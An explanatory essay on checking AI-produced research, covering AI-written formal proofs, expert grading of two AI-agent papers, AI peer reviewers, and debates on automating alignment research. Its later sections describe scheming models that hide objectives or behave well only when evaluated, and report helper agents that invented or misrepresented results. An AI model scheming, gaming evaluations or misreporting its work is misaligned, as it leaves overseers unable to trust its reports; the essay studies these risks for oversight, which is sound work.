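On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree closely with experiments, but nobody had shown that the underlying mathematics was sound. Existence is one part of a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's work did not address the other part, the mass gap, which requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

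In an announcement quoted in the critical blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI said that its models wrote the proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who said that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing such results called for its immediate release.

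Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee announced on 10 November that it was satisfied. The physicists had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, so they could vouch for the theorem without having followed the argument. They published about a million lines of the code but withheld the manuscript, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand".

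In response to criticism, the committee has since released all 1,147 pages, along with its assessments. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, the assessments mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The manuscript also covers two related theories, and the post describes the assessments of those parts as highly incomplete.

Critics disagree with the committee about which question the theorem answers. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, also on that blog, quotes a passage in the official description of the prize problem that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but may reveal little about that limit. The post says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and therefore doesn't solve the existence part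 of the problem.

The committee reached the opposite conclusion, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Their opinions carry weight, but the critic's objection is specific enough for other specialists to check by comparing the theorem with the description. Another proof checker would not help, because the disagreement is about what the English description requires. By contrast, mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it.

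### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof of the hypothesis were verified, mathematicians could drop that assumption without understanding the proof. But they would need to understand why it works to apply its methods to another problem or to find a shorter proof.

Alpöge acknowledges that he does not yet understand all of the proof. According to Mint (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. His work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. He wants to make the proof readable for people, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains some of the methods.

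The Navier–Stokes paper is short enough to read, but experts have had trouble learning from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says it "is not written for humans", but could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, says deeper insight into the equations could give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows. Even if a proof is correct, it provides little of that insight when few people can follow it.

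Mathematicians understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before AI agents wrote a formal one. Andrew Wiles completed his proof in the 1990s, and others have studied and extended its methods ever since. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents proved the theorem formally in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It does show that AI agents can now write a formal proof of a very difficult known theorem in days, whereas Hales and his collaborators needed years for the Kepler conjecture.

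Writing a formal proof can also help people understand an argument. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had doubts about a difficult proof of his own and asked for help checking it. As Lean (2026) recounts in a presentation, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it even though they did not fully understand it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Commelin's team had to work through the argument piece by piece to write the code, and nobody gains that experience when an AI system writes millions of lines unaided.

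AI systems can also explain formal proofs. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* says that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. Such explanations may have the same fault as the Navier–Stokes paper, since they can be clear and convincing but describe a different argument from the one in the code. Nobody can check an explanation of the Riemann proof by reading it against all 17 million lines. A mathematician could instead follow the explanation to write a new, shorter formal proof. If the kernel accepts that proof and the mathematician has kept to the explanation, the explanation contains a valid argument, whether or not Claude used the same one.

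## Cases from research that no program can verify

A program can check a formal proof because the proof contains every step its conclusion depends on, but a paper about an experiment describes only part of what the researchers did. No program can tell whether the experiment was a good test of the question, or whether the result justifies the conclusion. To find out, an evaluator needs records of the work, a good knowledge of the field, and sometimes new experiments.

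### What a finished paper leaves out

Suppose an AI agent tests 20 ideas, none of which works, and calls a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability that at least one idea appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only that idea, every statement in its paper may be true, and a reader can discover the problem only by learning about the other 19.

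Few developers of AI research systems publish the records needed to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined public information on 24 systems that carry out research, most built on language models. Developers had released code for 20 of the systems, but random seeds or execution records for only nine. Developers of nine systems reported some method of checking that their results were new, but that count is less certain because a second person classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

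Even with the code, an evaluator has to run the experiment again. In one of the agent projects described below, one late test occupied three high-end processors for nine hours. Repeating an experiment also may not settle a dispute over its result. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified the materials, and running the same analysis again would not have answered their objections.

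Relevant prior work that a paper fails to cite is harder to notice than a reference it invents. Anyone can look up a suspicious reference, but nothing in the paper shows that one is missing. To learn that somebody else had the same idea first, an evaluator must know the field or search its literature.

The step from results to conclusion still has to be checked. If four methods fail, a fifth might still work, and how strongly the failures suggest otherwise depends on how well the researcher chose the four. An evaluator can understand all the reported numbers and still lack the background to judge that choice.

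### Two papers graded by the people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave each to an AI agent. The papers were not public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The people who graded the agent's paper had already spent months on the same question.

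The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for computing. They could search the web, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The other was how to use the internal workings of a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, to detect when it has become less accurate on new data.

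Both graders rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its main conclusion. The agent had tried several internal signals without success and concluded that no such signal could help, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He knew from his own research that the signals it tried don't work, so he accepted that finding but not the general conclusion. The agent had also proposed a detector that ignores the model's internals. Nguyen recognised it as either a copy of one published method or a fraction of another, and he found that the main text and an appendix described it differently. The detector beat two established methods on artificial data. On real data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the paper didn't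 compare it with those two methods.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and noted that the results did not hold for a larger set of ten. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list associated with it, so a model might score well just by picking up the vocabulary. Africa also found it unclear what problem the approach solved, since the paper's main result was that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique.

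Kirgis and colleagues say that grading of this kind takes days from experts on the exact question, which is why they studied only two papers. They don't report how many hours each review took. The graders had already spent months on the question, and an outsider would first have to learn much of what they knew to reach the same judgement with the same confidence.

### What an outsider would have seen

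Somebody with a few hours and no background would have found reassuring signs. The agents had run hundreds of experiments, listed their limitations in detail, and supplied a script that reproduced every result in the paper. Running the script would have confirmed the numbers, but it would not have shown whether the experiments could answer the question.

No human outsiders graded the papers, so how they would have judged them is partly guesswork. The AI reviews give some indication. Each agent could send its draft to a second AI instance that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. That reviewer noticed much of what the experts noticed:

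| Paper | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's comment on the same point |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Draws a general conclusion from a few failures | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish it |
| TabPFN | Repeats earlier work | Uses standard methods and mostly confirms an existing belief |
| Personality | Traits appear hand-picked | Traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personality | Word-list measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of style |

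The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts'. It listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. An outsider could therefore have found most of the faults on the page but misjudged how much they mattered.

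These rejections don't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

A human reviewer might also have rejected both papers for superficial reasons, since they exceeded the conference's page limit and the graders found them hard to read. Better-written versions would lack these warning signs, but their experiments would be just as weak.

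Other problems were visible only in the agents' logs. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up on all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours of a planned 120, often after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. Someone who reads only the finished paper may assume that the negative result came after a serious effort to get a positive one. The logs also showed five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft.

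Reading the logs was itself a large job that involved at least nine people. They still disagreed about whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or became locked into an early belief.

The graders may have been too harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own preferred approaches, and they are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the reviews are detailed enough for other specialists to dispute, and a repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. The study can't show how often agents produce acceptable research, because it covers only two questions and newer models may do better.

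### Forty-five scientists rate the reviewers

When expert reviews take days, AI reviewers could save a lot of effort, and some organisations already use them widely. The AAAI conference produced AI reviews for all 22,977 submissions to its main track in 2026. Most earlier evaluations of AI reviewers compared their verdicts with human verdicts, which is a weak test because human verdicts vary so much. At NeurIPS, each of the two committees mentioned earlier rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

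Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, evaluated individual criticisms instead. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, that had published the human reviews. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same early versions of the papers as the human reviewers. Forty-five scientists in matching specialties then judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers was correct. They rated the significance of the correct criticisms and, for those with at least some significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

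The ratings took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and nearly six hours per paper. That is roughly how long it takes to check whether a set of reviews can be trusted, without reviewing the paper itself.

On a measure combining all three criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two AI reviewers did about as well as the best-rated humans. All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

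The comparison puts the AI reviewers at a disadvantage in one way, because the scientists' ratings determined which human counted as the best, but it favours them in others. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nine on average, including minor ones that lower a reviewer's score. They also told the AI reviewers to support every criticism with quotations, which human reviewers rarely do. These instructions may explain some of the AI reviewers' lead on evidence.

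Incorrect criticisms also take up the paper's authors' time, since they have to investigate each one before dismissing it. The scientists' comments pointed to 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over several files, or exaggerated small faults.

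### Why similar reviewers make a weaker panel

Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers were three models from different companies, so buying reviews from several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

As with a second screen, an extra reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the others miss. Agreement among reviewers is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of making a particular false objection. Three independent reviewers would all make it in only one paper out of 1,000, so an editor could reasonably take unanimous criticism seriously. If the reviewers share the misunderstanding, all three make the false objection in one paper out of ten.

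We can't tell from the overlap figure where between these extremes real AI reviewers fall. Two reviewers who both report the paper's worst flaw overlap for a good reason, and reviewers limited to five criticisms tend to report the most obvious problems. Human reviewers may overlap less partly because they write longer lists. To measure how much a panel loses, somebody would need to know about flaws that all its members missed.

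Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers miss some of the same things. *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on using language models to evaluate research, cites a 2026 study by Rajakumar and others in which AI reviews covered a narrower range of themes than human reviews and paid less attention to interpretation and originality. Nguyen's main objections to the TabPFN paper concerned those two qualities. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings in new criticisms, but replacing the panel with three AI reviewers loses some of the variety that makes a panel useful.

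### Ten papers and one judgement about safety

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has all of these difficulties. Several AI developers hope AI agents will do much of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

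In one plan, the current AI model helps people research whether its successor is safe to use. All the research has to be combined into one estimate of the probability that the successor is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because they can't release the successor just to see whether it causes a disaster. They then have to judge how much each result reveals about the successor.

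Then they have to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the successor is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, together they raise the odds against scheming to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten results depend on whether the shared theory is right, they provide about as much evidence as one paper. The odds are then about 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 33%. Every paper could report its own experiment correctly in both cases.

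People can check papers for shared assumptions, but the work grows quickly with the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related, and ten papers form 1,013 groups of two or more. An agent could reduce the work by selecting a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its selection.

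Human researchers make shared errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse in AI-written research. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. And agents can produce far more papers than people have time to review.

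Scientists usually correct their mistakes because later experiments expose them. For much of the 19th century, physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety estimate is wrong, there might not be a chance to try again.

This is an argument about what may happen, not a measurement. The overlap among AI reviewers is some evidence that models make related judgements, though it comes from reviews of natural science, not alignment experiments. Parts of the argument also go beyond the cost of checking, because Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and more hours of the same judgement would not correct that.

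### Judging how the research was made

A year earlier, the writer Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though he considers several kinds of failure plausible.

Much of Carlsmith's hope comes from dividing research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, a single number measures the result, such as a model's error rate. In what he calls normal science, researchers can run experiments, make predictions and check the mathematics, though no single number measures the result. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue. People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and notes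 that experiments on AI models are unusually quick to run.

He also points out that evaluators can examine the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden. If the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, the same review may be enough. With an AI system, such evidence could come from studying its behaviour in many situations or examining its internal workings.

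Evaluators can also test whether good performance carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results on level 2 are some evidence that the model will do well on level 3. The method could save a great deal of checking, because evaluators can check each output less closely when they trust the process that produced it. It fails if the model behaves well only when it expects to be evaluated, so Carlsmith considers detecting scheming especially important.

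Bowkis and colleagues consider a similar approach and are less confident in it. Nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task that nobody can mark. Success on level 2 supports trust at level 3 only if the two levels require the same abilities, which evaluators may be unable to confirm.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could withhold a recent string theory result from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach it. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with completed research that a model has not seen.

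The two sides therefore agree on much of what to try next, and both consider an overall judgement on safety partly conceptual. They disagree about how much of the experimental work is as easy to evaluate as it looks. According to Bowkis and colleagues, even a routine test for bad behaviour involves deciding which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did.

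The two rejected papers reported experiments, so they are the kind of research Carlsmith expects people to evaluate well, and the experts did reach firm verdicts. But the faults lay mostly in choices of data, measures and interpretation, and the experts recognised how serious those faults were because they had spent months on the same questions. It may be possible to check two papers this way, but checking thousands could take far too much expert time.

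### Success on problems with a score

AI agents have done much better on alignment problems that already have a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave agents ten known faults in a language model, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to prompts that bypass its safety training. Public benchmarks already measured each fault. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve the scores without making the model much less capable.

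The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure. Agents that optimise a benchmark may merely learn its peculiarities, so the researchers also tried the methods on a held-back benchmark, in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

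People had to produce a method in one attempt, without using its scores to improve it, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agents are better researchers. It does show that evaluation can take little effort once somebody has built a good measure. A program could score any number of proposed methods, and people needed to examine only the most successful ones closely.

The ten faults were well characterised, as the title indicates. Other people had already done the part of the work that required judgement, which was deciding what counts as deception and writing tests for it. A held-back benchmark can show that a method works on only one test, but not that all the tests share a mistaken idea of deception. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents later design the measures too, any flaw in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

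### Verification debt

Researchers rarely wait for every earlier result to be checked. *Managing Verification Debt*, the commentary on AI-assisted research quoted earlier, uses "verification debt" for the validation still outstanding when people rely on a result. The debt begins when people stop treating an unchecked idea as a guess and use it as a reason for something else, such as the design of an experiment. The idea may well be true, but nobody has yet shown that there are sufficient grounds to rely on it.

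In the rule p × d × L > c, debt makes L grow. Suppose a claim takes three hours to check and has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the error will eventually be found, and each later piece of work that depends on the claim will take five hours to redo. With two dependent pieces, an early check saves an average of one hour, so it isn't worth the three hours it takes. It becomes worthwhile once more than six pieces depend on the claim. A team should therefore check a claim before building much on it, but needn't check ideas it may soon abandon.

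The commentary recommends something similar. Teams would keep a map of which claims depend on which sources, assumptions and tests. Before certain steps, such as a costly experiment, they would have to check the claims that matter for that step, or a named person would have to accept the risk. If an assumption turned out to be wrong, the map would show what else to re-examine. The map would take time to maintain, and a tidy one could make a weak argument look strong.

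Calling unchecked work "debt" implies that it accumulates and that checking it later takes more work. There is good evidence that it accumulates. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled, and later changes presumably built on some of them. Errors also spread to work that depends on them, as the sign error in OpenAI's mathematical release did. The wrong answers in FrontierMath distorted the scores of every model tested on them, so Epoch AI had to produce new scores.

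The evidence that checks take more work the longer they are delayed is thinner. The commentary argues that people forget where assumptions came from and start to mistake familiarity for understanding. This is plausible, but the commentary reports no original study and describes its framework as "testable propositions". FrontierMath is a partial counterexample. By the time Epoch AI searched for errors, AI systems could do much of the searching, so waiting had made the check easier, even though more scores then needed correcting. Whether delay adds more work than it saves will depend on how fast dependent work accumulates and how fast checking tools improve. The commentary proposes that researchers record how many claims remain unchecked, how old they are, how much depends on them and how long they take to resolve.
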